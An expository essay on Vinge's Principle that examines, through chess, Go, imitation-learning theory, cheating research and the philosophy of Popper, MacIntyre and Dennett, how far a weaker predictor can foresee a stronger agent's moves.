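# Why exactly predicting a smarter agent's moves would require matching its competence

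## Why knowing a stronger player's moves would let you play them

Vinge's Principle is the claim that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, at least where perfect play is out of reach. It is named after Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science-fiction writer who ran into the problem while trying to write a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, later generalized Vinge's complaint about fiction into the principle. It comes up most often in discussions of AI, because engineers can build systems that outperform them, but the reasoning applies to any contest of skill.

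The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could make those moves and play at least as well. None of Deep Blue's programmers could play at that level, so it seems that in building the machine they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* reaches this conclusion in an article from a now-defunct online encyclopedia, much of which Yudkowsky wrote.

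Here, the agent is the player or system whose moves are being predicted, and the predictor is the person or system trying to name those moves in advance. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position. Competence is how well a policy does at a given task, measured by its results against a given range of opponents or problems. Exact prediction means naming the agent's move before the agent makes it, in every position that arises. "Intelligence" is a looser word than any of these, and much of the trouble with the principle comes from confusing general intelligence with competence at one task.

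### The story Campbell turned down

The first story Vinge sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", was about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised by technical means. It appeared in the March 1966 issue of *Analog*, according to the bibliography in Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell. The reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints at length Vinge's account of this, from a note in one of his collections.

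Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or after they have gone senile. Campbell had not mentioned the last option. Vinge needed such devices for the rest of his career. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that one way out is a disaster large enough to knock technology back to a level an author can describe. His best-known novels use a stranger device, which he explained in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. He divided the galaxy into zones and decreed that superhuman intelligence is impossible in some of them. All these devices spare the author from supplying the next thing a superhuman mind would do.

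Yudkowsky's rewording, called Vinge's Law, is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Yudkowsky allows for some cheating. An author can plant the means of solving a problem several chapters ahead, so that the character appears to improvise. An author can also set only puzzles that the character can solve, and can declare that a brilliant-sounding plan works, when in life many such plans fail. Speed of thought is also much easier to fake than depth, since, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that takes the writer months.

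The cheats work in fiction because the author picks the problems, takes as long as necessary, and decides whether the answer was right. A chess player has none of these advantages against an opponent, so the argument applies most strictly in chess.

### The argument in steps

Write *A*(*s*) for the move the agent plays in position *s*, and *P*(*s*) for the move the predictor says the agent will play there.

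1. The agent has a policy, so *A*(*s*) exists for every position *s*.
2. Suppose the predictor is right in every position it would meet if it played in the agent's place. In all those positions, *P*(*s*) = *A*(*s*).
3. The predictor now takes the agent's seat against the same opponents and follows one rule: play the predicted move.
4. Both start from the same position, so the first move is the same. If every move so far has been the same, the same opponent will have given the same replies, and the position on the board is one the agent would have reached too. The next move is then the agent's as well. By induction, the whole game is the game the agent would have played.
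5. The same games give the same results, and results measure competence. So the predictor has at its disposal a policy exactly as competent as the agent's.
6. It follows that a predictor with no such policy at its disposal cannot do what step 2 supposes.

The argument depends on step 3, which turns a prediction into a policy. A predictor that always plays the predicted move is following the agent's own policy, so it cannot score worse than the agent. It does not need to understand any of the moves. It might do better if it occasionally noticed and corrected one of the agent's mistakes, which is why the usual wording is "at least as well".

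If an agent chooses its moves at random, knowing its probabilities is enough to play as well as it does, even without predicting its exact moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safest policy is to play each option at random a third of the time. A child can follow that policy and get the same results, though nobody can predict the next throw. The example also shows that, although a strong player will be hard to predict, being hard to predict is no sign of strength. The LessWrong forum post *more on predicting agents* explores measuring relative intelligence by who can predict whom, and one reader pointed out that by this measure nothing is smarter than a true random number generator.

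### Five conditions the argument needs

The argument is nearly conclusive in chess, but it depends on five conditions, each of which can fail in ordinary ways.

A predictor who wants to play as well as a stronger player by copying its moves must be able to predict them in every position that comes up in the predictor's own games. A student who has memorized the six games of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov can recite all of Deep Blue's moves. But once a new opponent makes a move Kasparov didn't, the student can't tell from those games what Deep Blue would play.

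The predictions also have to be exact. A commentator may correctly foresee that the champion is about to attack on the king's side, and that might be useful to know, but to play the champion's move you need to know which piece goes to which square. How much playing strength a roughly correct prediction would give you is a separate empirical question.

Predicting a stronger player's moves lets you play them only if you can do it in time. An analyst who needs a whole night to work out what a grandmaster would play in a five-minute game will lose on time before making a move, even if every prediction is right. One reader of the Arbital article asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by carrying out its computations on paper. The reader granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and for that reason questioned whether the machine was more intelligent or merely faster.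 Niven draws the same distinction from a writer's point of view in his remark about puzzles.

The fourth condition is that the predictor must be able to make the same move, with the same information and the same aim. A good tennis player can tell from the toss exactly where a serve will go and still be unable to hit that serve, because serving takes physical skill as well as a choice of where to aim, and the player has predicted only the choice. The predictor may also have more information than the player. A viewer of televised poker sees everybody's cards and can often tell when a player will fold, but would see only one hand in the player's seat. Aims matter too, since parents who know which sweet their child will pick have not shown any skill at achieving their own aims.

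A predictor may also know the stronger player's move and choose not to play it. Another reader of *more on predicting agents* imagined two people, Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do but thinks the other's approach is worse, so whichever of them is wrong keeps using the less effective strategy. This doesn't undermine the argument, which is about what the predictor could achieve by following its own predictions. But a perfect predictor might not look like a strong player, because it would also have to know that the agent was worth copying.

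Last, the prediction must be the predictor's own work, which Arbital covers with the phrase "without machine aid". A pupil who can see a neighbour's exam paper can predict every answer the neighbour will hand in without learning anything. This condition is the hardest of the five to pin down, because every chess player has learned from books and other people's games. A workable approach is to ask whether the predictor has the competence alone or only together with its source of help. The pupil and neighbour together can pass the exam. Similarly, if a person predicts the agent's moves with a computer, the pair has the agent's competence, as the argument requires, even though the person alone does not.

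### Surer of the result than of the move

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and as they improved it they grew more confident that it would. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being unsure of a stronger agent's next move while being confident of the result it will reach. The combination seems odd at first, because the agent reaches that result only through its moves.

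A thought experiment in the same article shows the difference between predicting a player's moves and predicting who will win. On each turn, a spectator gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are twenty, the spectator can fall back on 5% each. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The spectator therefore gives the same probabilities to both machines' moves on any given turn, but no sensible spectator expects both machines to win. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed very unlikely, that is bad news for its opponent, because the machine has presumably found something good that the spectator missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is most likely a blunder.

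The spectator knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their chance of winning, and a list of move probabilities does not include this knowledge. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need it, because it could work through every line of play and see where each one leads. Vingean uncertainty therefore exists only for reasoners that cannot do all of that computation.

Someone who can't predict a more capable agent's exact actions has to plan without knowing them. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that will become more capable over time. It should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without knowing exactly what that self will do. In their example, a traveller visiting a new city plans the driving route beforehand but leaves the individual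 steps to their future self, who will be better placed to choose them. Similarly, people who build a machine to outperform them have to approve its design based on what it will tend to bring about, because they can't list its actions in advance.

### What a weaker predictor has to get wrong

Step 6 rejects the assumption in step 2 that the predictor is right in *every* position it would meet. It therefore establishes only that the predictor is wrong in at least one of those positions, and that the mistake sometimes makes it do worse. The argument doesn't show whether the predictor is wrong in most positions. This conclusion is much weaker than "you can't predict something smarter than you", which is how people usually quote step 6.

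Suppose a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The agent averages 0.9 a game against some range of opponents, while the predictor can average at most 0.5 against them by any method, including playing its own predictions. Now suppose both play the same games, with the same opponents and the same luck, and the predictor plays the moves it predicts the agent would make. Their games are identical until the first wrong prediction, so they get the same score in any game without one. Their scores in a single game can differ by at most one point, so for their averages to differ by at least 0.4, at least 40% of the games must contain a wrong prediction.

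If the agent makes forty moves in a game, one error in 40% of games is one error in every hundred moves. The match rate, meaning the share of positions in which the predicted move is the move played, could therefore be as high as 99%. The argument by itself allows a player at 0.5 to predict the moves of a much stronger player, at 0.9, with that accuracy. No real club player comes anywhere near this with a grandmaster, but the reason depends on chess itself and how people play it, and one would have to study both to find it.

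How often a weaker predictor errs depends on the task. *More on predicting agents* gives a toy model in which the agent acts according to a polynomial of degree *k* and the predictor can only form models that are polynomials of degree *j*. When *j* is larger than *k*, perfect prediction is possible in principle. When *j* is smaller, some predictions will generally fail, and almost all will if they must be exactly right. For example, a straight line crosses a parabola at two points at most, so a predictor limited to straight lines can be exactly right about a quadratic agent on no more than two inputs. A weaker predictor errs much less often in chess, because a position usually offers only a few dozen legal moves, many of them plainly bad, and when one side captures a queen, the other's recapture is usually easy to predict.

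### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the boldest statement of the principle as a theorem. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Then that person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

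This is the Deep Blue argument without the chess, but that argument partly depended on the chess setting. Inferring "can make the same decisions" from "can predict the decisions" requires the last three of the five conditions, and the proof mentions none of them. A person who predicted each decision correctly but finished a week late, or who read the decisions off a second copy of the machine, would satisfy the supposition as worded without being any smarter than before. Defining "predict" to include the conditions makes the proof sound, but it then applies only to unaided people working under a time limit.

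Once repaired, the proof shows only that the person can't predict all of the smarter agent's decisions. It has to suppose that the person predicts all of them, because someone who could predict only some could copy only those, and no contradiction would follow. Read this way, the theorem is correct but modest, and in places Yampolskiy does state it this way, writing that a lower intelligence "can't accurately predict all decisions" of a higher one. He also grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

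Other claims in the paper go beyond what the proof supports. One is a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This may be roughly true in some fields, but the proof guarantees only that there is at least one error, so it doesn't show how errors grow. Another is the conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion requires the decision the person fails to foresee to be a dangerous one, and the proof doesn't show which decision it is. For example, an observer may be unable to predict any of a chess program's moves and still be right that all of them will be legal.

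Yampolskiy also cites two results from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour, and Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. Both are serious obstacles to prediction, but they apply even when the observer is smarter than the program. The paper quotes a passage from Arbital on how a system could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people handle badly.

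### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher of science Karl Popper used the idea that predicting something exactly means already having it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against the belief that history follows laws that would let social scientists predict its course. Popper argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and is therefore unpredictable, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the underlying claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor that could do so would already have those results.

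Popper's version is tidier than the chess version in one respect. Stating a future theory in full means already having it, whereas someone can foresee a serve without being able to hit it. His argument also differs from the chess one because the predictor and the stronger party are the same society at two dates, so neither has to take another's place.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes two objections to Popper's argument, and both are worth testing against Vinge's Principle. The first is that the argument is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but this does not show that there is any. Likewise, students cannot know the answers they do not know, but this does not show that they will get any questions wrong. Yampolskiy's proof is open to the same objection, since it defines superintelligence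 as smarter than any person and leaves open whether such a thing will exist. The chess argument avoids the objection because Deep Blue's scores, rather than a definition, showed that it played better than its programmers.

The second objection is that Popper's argument, even if it works, shows only that no one can foresee *all* the important developments in history. A Marxist who claims to foresee just one of them, the end of capitalism, could accept every step of the argument. This is the gap between "at least one" and "most" again. According to the same article, people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without any idea how to build a set. They were in much the same position as Deep Blue's programmers, who had a fair idea of the result but not of the moves.

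The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because to predict it would have been to invent it. He had been lecturing on unpredictability in human affairs since at least 1972, the date of a recording shared in Syscoi's *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021). The wheel example fits the five conditions well, provided the prediction is exact. An exact prediction would have to describe the disc, the axle and how one turns on the other, which is the inventor's work. A vaguer prediction, such as that people will one day find an easier way to move heavy loads, would also be true, but making it would not require inventing anything.

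The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists four sources of unpredictability in MacIntyre's account. The first is invention, with the wheel as an example. The others are that people cannot foresee some of their own future choices, that social life resembles a game in which each player responds to the rest, and that small accidents can have large effects. Only invention involves a predictor who lacks something the inventor has, whereas accidents surprise clever and dull observers alike. MacIntyre also accepted that people can make modest predictions and could not live well without them. He objected to social scientists and managers who claimed to predict much more.

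## How much strength an imperfect guess at Kasparov's moves gives

A weaker player cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves but can still judge which ones are likely. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about how strong a player using such guesses would be. Yudkowsky, a very weak player, gives each legal move in a position a probability of being Kasparov's choice. A computer then plays a whole game by drawing its moves at random from those probabilities, as RandomBlue does with a spectator's guesses about Deep Blue.

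Yudkowsky supposes that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that Kasparov plays about one in ten of the moves rated at 10%. Giving every legal move the same probability would also be calibrated, so a useful forecast must separate likely moves from unlikely ones as well. If one person is 90% sure of each of ten quiz answers and gets one wrong, while another is 80% sure of each and gets two wrong, both are calibrated, but the first knows more.

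### Why calibrated guesses make a bad player

The randomized Kasparov would lose to Yudkowsky, even though the real Kasparov would easily beat him. This is partly because Yudkowsky always plays the best move he can see, whereas the randomized Kasparov plays that move only as often as Yudkowsky expected the real Kasparov to.

The rest of the reason is that the machine plays unlikely moves whether or not they work. Suppose that on every turn Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 2% to moves that seem to throw away the queen. If he is calibrated, Kasparov plays such a move about once in fifty turns, but the forecast contains almost no information about when he should. Kasparov does it in positions where the sacrifice works, while the machine does it at random and has a 55% chance of doing it at least once over forty turns.

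Yudkowsky's example of a dreadful move is opening the game by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares, to g4. At Las Palmas in 1996, Kasparov agonized over pushing a pawn to g4 on move 20 against Viswanathan Anand. He couldn't make it work, played something else and drew. His helpers told him right after the game that the push would have won, according to ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*.

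The machine could avoid the long shots by always playing the move with the highest probability, but it would then play only about as well as Yudkowsky. *Belief in Intelligence*, his follow-up essay, explains that an amateur who has to guess the next move of Kasparov, or of some lesser grandmaster, can only look for the best move. The amateur therefore gives the same answer for both players, and it is the move the amateur would have played. Believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the amateur's forecast of who will win.

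Deep Blue's surprising moves tend to be good because, unlike RandomBlue, it compares moves before choosing one. Arbital points out that it plays a move only after rating it above every alternative, including the one the spectator thought best.

### Objections from readers

Some readers thought the pawn example contradicted itself. If Yudkowsky is sure that Kasparov would never open that way, he should give the move a probability near zero, and the machine will almost never play it. If the machine plays it often enough to matter, his probability was too high and he wasn't calibrated. This is a fair criticism of the example, because even a weak player knows the move is bad. It doesn't apply to positions where the amateur can't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder. An honest forecast then has to give the sacrifice some probability, so the machine will sometimes play it when it is a blunder.

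Another reader suspected that the machine plays badly because it picks each move separately, and so may switch plans partway through. Someone replied that most chess engines keep no strategy from one move to the next and still compete with top players. The reply seems right, since a policy that gives a good move in every position needs no memory of earlier plans.

One reader suggested having Kasparov predict himself. Kasparov would look at a vast number of positions and say how likely he would be to play each move, and a machine would choose its moves at random according to those probabilities. The reader expected the machine to be extremely strong but wondered whether Kasparov could still beat it. If his probabilities exactly matched his own habits, the machine would get the same results as he does against other opponents. But to give such probabilities, he would have to know what he would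 find after ten minutes' thought in each position. If he answered more quickly, he would give some probability to moves that further thought would have ruled out, and the machine would sometimes play them.

The same reasoning suggests that a machine drawing on Yudkowsky's predictions of *himself* would beat the one drawing on his predictions of Kasparov. Yudkowsky knows his own habits well but Kasparov's badly, and the errors in a bad copy of a strong player can make it play worse than a good copy of a weak one.

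### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a much better predictor, the imitator, has a match rate of 95% and plays its single best guess on every turn. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches all forty of the agent's moves in a game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. In the other 87% of games, it plays at least one move the agent wouldn't have played.

This figure understates the imitator's strength, because many mismatches do not weaken its position. When five moves are equally good, two players of identical strength who choose among them at random will agree only a fifth of the time. Measuring the imitator's strength requires adding up how much each mismatch weakens its position.

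Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the score to expect if someone plays move *a* in position *s* and the agent then takes over for the rest of the game. As before, *A*(*s*) is the agent's move and *P*(*s*) the predicted one. The cost of the prediction is

*c*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *A*(*s*)) − *Q*(*s*, *P*(*s*)).

The drop in the chance of winning from playing the predicted move instead of the agent's is zero when the two moves are the same or equally good. It is 1 when the predicted move turns a certain win into a certain loss. It can be negative if the imitator avoids one of the agent's mistakes.

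Next, imagine a row of hybrid players. Hybrid 0 is the agent. Hybrid 1 plays the imitator's move on the first turn and the agent's moves from then on, hybrid 2 plays the imitator's moves on the first two turns, and so on up to hybrid *T*, which is the imitator for all *T* turns. The gap in results between agent and imitator is the sum of the gaps between neighbours in this row. Hybrids *k* − 1 and *k* play identically for the first *k* − 1 turns, so they reach the same positions equally often. On turn *k* one plays the agent's move and the other the imitator's, and after that both play as the agent. The gap between them is therefore the average of *c*(*s*) over the positions the imitator reaches on turn *k*. Adding up all the turns gives

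agent's average score − imitator's average score = average of [*c*(*s*₁) + *c*(*s*₂) + … + *c*(*s*ₜ)],

where *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are the positions in which the imitator has to move in one of its own games. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use this swapping argument to prove a result about machines that learn by copying an expert.

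The gap between the agent's average score and the imitator's is the number of mismatches per game times the average number of points lost on each. The match rate determines only the number of mismatches. Suppose the agent averages 0.90 points a game. An imitator with a match rate of 90% makes four mismatches in forty moves. If it errs only between moves of nearly equal value, losing an average of 0.005 points each time, the gap is 0.02 and the imitator averages 0.88.

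Now suppose another imitator matches 99% of moves, with a single mismatch in four games out of ten. If each mismatch turns a position worth 0.95 into one worth 0.20, the imitator scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 less than the agent, or 0.60. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, the imitator that matches 90% of moves is about 35 points weaker than the agent, and the one that matches 99% is about 310 points weaker. The second case is plausible because a weak predictor could get all the quiet moves right and miss the sacrifices.

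### Errors that lead to more errors

The sum runs over positions from the imitator's own games, but people usually measure a match rate on records of the agent's games. An imitator that has learned only from a champion's games has seen how the champion handles good positions, but one bad move may put it in a position the champion would never have allowed, where its predictions are much less reliable.

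Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much worse than the expert an imitator can do. They assumed a task of *T* steps, with up to one point lost at each step, and an imitator that errs at a rate ε on positions the expert reaches. The chance that its first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, and it may then go wrong on all the remaining steps, losing at most *T* points. Summing over the *T* steps where the first error could occur gives an extra loss of at most *T*²ε. With forty steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 16 points, compared with 0.4 if each error affected only its own step.

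Real losses can grow in this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It errs at a rate ε when given the correct previous item, but in use it works from its own previous output, so mistakes carry forward. With ε at 1%, their formula gives about 6.4 expected mistakes in forty steps.

The limit on the imitator's expected loss is lower in chess, because a whole game is worth only one point. The loss is at most *T*ε, or 0.4 in the same example, which is the same limit found in the previous section by counting games with a wrong prediction.

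Ross and colleagues fix this by letting the imitator make its mistakes during training. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains an imitator on the expert's games. The imitator then plays on its own, and the expert shows what it would have done in each position. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier examples, trains a new imitator on the whole collection, and repeats. They tested it on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

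DAgger works because it lowers the imitator's error rate in the positions that its own moves lead to. If that rate is ε and no mismatch does more than *u* damage, the total damage over *T* moves is at most *uT*ε. *u* is small when the expert could soon recover from any slip, as a driver who has drifted towards the edge of the track usually can. It is larger in chess, because a player who has lost a queen for nothing usually can't get it back. DAgger also needs an expert who will answer questions throughout the training, and Kasparov's opponents have only his published games.

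More recent work shows that interactive correction is less necessary than it seemed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators that learn only from recorded games but use a different measure of error, the logarithmic loss. Instead of counting mismatches, it charges the imitator the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's actual move. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so an imitator that minimizes the total is in effect fitting whole games. For an expert that always plays the same move in the same position, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap in results is no more than

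8*R* × ln(2*N*/δ) / *n*,

where *R* is the largest total payoff, *N* is the number of policies the imitator can choose from, and *n* is the number of recorded games. The length of the game does not appear. The proof uses the fact that the agent's game and the imitator's are identical until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the game is the same whichever of them is playing.

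The length of the task matters again if any of several conditions fails. If payoffs accumulate step by step, *R* grows with the length. If the imitator learns a separate rule for every move number instead of one rule for the whole game, ln *N* grows with the length too, and interactive correction can help again. If the expert chooses at random and payoffs accumulate, the number of recorded games the imitator needs can grow with the square of the length. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not widen the gap.

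The most important condition for Vinge's Principle is that the expert's own policy must be among the *N* policies the imitator can choose from. So the theorem is about learners that could become as good as the expert given enough examples. A club player who can't calculate as deeply as Kasparov isn't such a learner, however many of Kasparov's games they study. The penalty for long games disappears under an assumption that a weaker predictor may not satisfy.

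### How often real players find the engine's move

Tournament games show how far actual players are from the match rates in these examples. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared players' moves with the first choices of Rybka 3, then a leading chess engine. They grouped the games by the players' ratings and left out the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The figures below are for games from 2006 to 2009. The error is how much worse the players' moves were than the engine's choices on average, measured in pawns, with differences scaled down when one side was well ahead.

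| Players' Elo rating | Moves matching the engine | Average error per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2600 | 54.2% | 0.064 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |

A player rated 1,100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 99.8%, but matches Rybka's choice on only about five more moves in forty. The average error falls by more than half over the same rating range. These players were trying to win, not to guess Rybka's moves. But the two tasks are much the same for anyone who guesses the engine's move by finding the best move they can, so a 1600-rated player would probably guess right a little over 40% of the time.

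A player can evidently be as strong as an engine and still often choose different moves. The 2700-rated players in the table were about as strong as the engine, which Regan and Haworth put at roughly 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, but they chose a different move 44% of the time. The 1600-rated players were much weaker than the engine and missed most of its moves.

Being stronger doesn't make an engine good at predicting weaker players either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Leela, a neural network engine, on games played by humans rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. One strong version matched 40% of the players' moves at each rating, and no version matched more than 46%. To predict an 1100-rated player's moves, an engine would have to predict which mistakes such a player makes.

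The size of an error in pawns does not determine how many points it loses. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that the average error per move rises as either side gets further ahead, much more sharply for humans than for computers. Many of these errors probably make little difference to the result, since a player who is a rook up can lose half a pawn's worth of advantage and still win.

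### What a few of the engine's moves are worth

Research on cheating measures more directly how much knowing a stronger player's moves helps. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of the engine Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, play each other. A full-strength copy, rated 3190, could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Keren averaged each result over a million games. Without help, White scored about 0.51.

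The timing of the help mattered far more than the amount. One engine move at a random point made no visible difference, and five raised White's score only to 0.585. But when the helper stepped in once, when its move would gain at least as much as it could expect to gain by waiting, White scored 0.705, an improvement more than twice as large as that from five random moves. Two well-timed moves raised the score to 0.822. White reached 0.907 with up to four moves under a simpler rule, where the helper stepped in whenever the immediate gain was large enough.

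Human players would gain less, because they are worse than a weakened engine at turning an advantage into a win. Keren compared the games with human games at the same rating and gave a cautious estimate of 0.63 for a single well-timed move. That is still a large gain from one move, but the helper also compares both players' likely moves on every turn to decide when to step in. A weak player who could predict the engine's move once per game, but didn't know which move mattered, would gain almost nothing, about as much as from one random engine move.

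Such help also hardly shows in the overall quality of a player's moves. In a simulation in *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), a cheater used an engine only in the hardest positions of each forty-move game. A test based on move quality reliably detected the cheating over a match only when the engine supplied between a fifth and a third of the moves, or about eight to thirteen per game. In Keren's experiment, one or two engine moves per game were enough to change the result of many games.

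## Predicting Dennett's chess computer by assuming it is rational

Most people who play against a chess computer predict its replies by finding the best reply they can and assuming the computer will find it too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this habit. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he compared three ways an opponent might try to predict the computer's moves, which he called stances.

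### Three stances

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, a physicist could predict a chess computer's move this way by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed move, though Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor". In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer when something has gone wrong with it, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing.

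Someone who takes the design stance ignores a system's physics and assumes that it will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone who can read the dial can predict when the alarm will ring, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. To predict a chess computer's move from the design stance, someone would have to follow its program, instruction by instruction, until it yields a move. By 1971 the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way in practice.

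That leaves the intentional stance, which is to predict a system by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and goals. (Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as beliefs and desires are.) *True Believers* breaks this method down roughly as follows.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
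3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and wants would do, and predict that.

A chess computer ought to believe that the pieces stand where they do and move as the rules allow. It ought to want checkmate and, along the way, to win pieces and protect its own. We then predict that it will make the move that best serves those wants. Working out its beliefs can be subtle, because the computer may have information about its opponent. If it has data showing that the opponent can't see four moves ahead, or is too fond of trading knights for bishops, its best move may be a trap.

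In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. He wrote that someone could refuse to treat it as if it had them, but would then lose to it. Ten years later he argued that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable when treated as having them. The steps of the prediction are the same on either view.

The intentional stance works best for predicting results. In one of Dennett's examples, an observer hears a woman on the telephone tell her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour. The observer predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way. The observer doesn't need to know the route, because the husband will deal with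 whatever comes up. Similarly, Dennett says, we can often be confident which side a politician will take in a speech without being able to predict the words.

### The predictor's own best move

Step 4 is easy when the problem is easy. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He could bet on this because he knew the answer himself.

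In most chess positions, nobody knows the best move for certain, so step 4 gives the best move the predictor can see. The predicted move is the same whether the opponent is a weak program or Deep Blue, as with Yudkowsky's amateur guessing at grandmasters' moves.

Dennett acknowledged that predicting the computer's move by assuming it is rational can fail because the predictor doesn't know what information or goals the computer has, because these don't single out one best move, or because "I simply am not so good as the computer" at finding it. He gave this last possibility half a sentence, perhaps because the best programs of 1971 played no better than club amateurs, and a competent player of the time could usually find any move they could.

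Dennett also described how to correct the method with experience. The predictor starts by assuming that the computer is highly rational, then lowers that estimate whenever its play reveals a flaw. Similarly, a teacher who has noticed that a pupil overlooks long diagonal bishop moves can leave those moves out when predicting the pupil's play. But the predictor can't make the opposite correction for a stronger agent, because that would require adding considerations that the agent sees and the predictor doesn't.

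The stance still gives a probable lower bound on how good the agent's move will be. An agent that compares moves at least as well as the predictor will probably play something at least as good as the predicted move, because it could have played that move and would only choose another if it preferred it. In the earlier notation, *Q*(*s*, *A*(*s*)) is usually no lower than *Q*(*s*, *P*(*s*)), although the agent can still make a mistake.

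Suppose a club player is thinking of leaving a knight undefended and sees that the engine could take it. If the engine is rational, it will take the knight unless it has another move that is at least as good. The player can therefore expect to end up at least as badly off as the capture would leave them, though that may be less bad than they think if they have overlooked a counterattack. Now suppose the player considers a different move and sees no good reply to it. Assuming the engine is rational can help the player avoid a bad move, but it can't show that this one is safe, because the engine may have a crushing reply that the player has missed.

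### AlphaGo's move 37

Dennett made a more modest claim for the stance in *True Believers*. Chess would be dull if players could always predict each other's moves, he wrote, but only "perhaps half a dozen" of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. So even when the stance can't pick out one move, it can rule out most of them.

Predicting an opponent by assuming it is rational works well when the opponent is the predictor's equal. If the opponent is stronger, the predictor can rule out only moves it sees no reason to play, and the opponent may see a reason. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points.

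In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which players had long thought was too far out in that kind of position. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

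AlphaGo included a neural network, trained on human games, that estimated how likely a human player was to choose each move. It gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about thirty times more likely to play it. Anyone who used this network to narrow the list of candidate moves would have eliminated move 37. AlphaGo used the network only to guide which moves to examine, then chose between them by working through possible continuations and comparing where they led.

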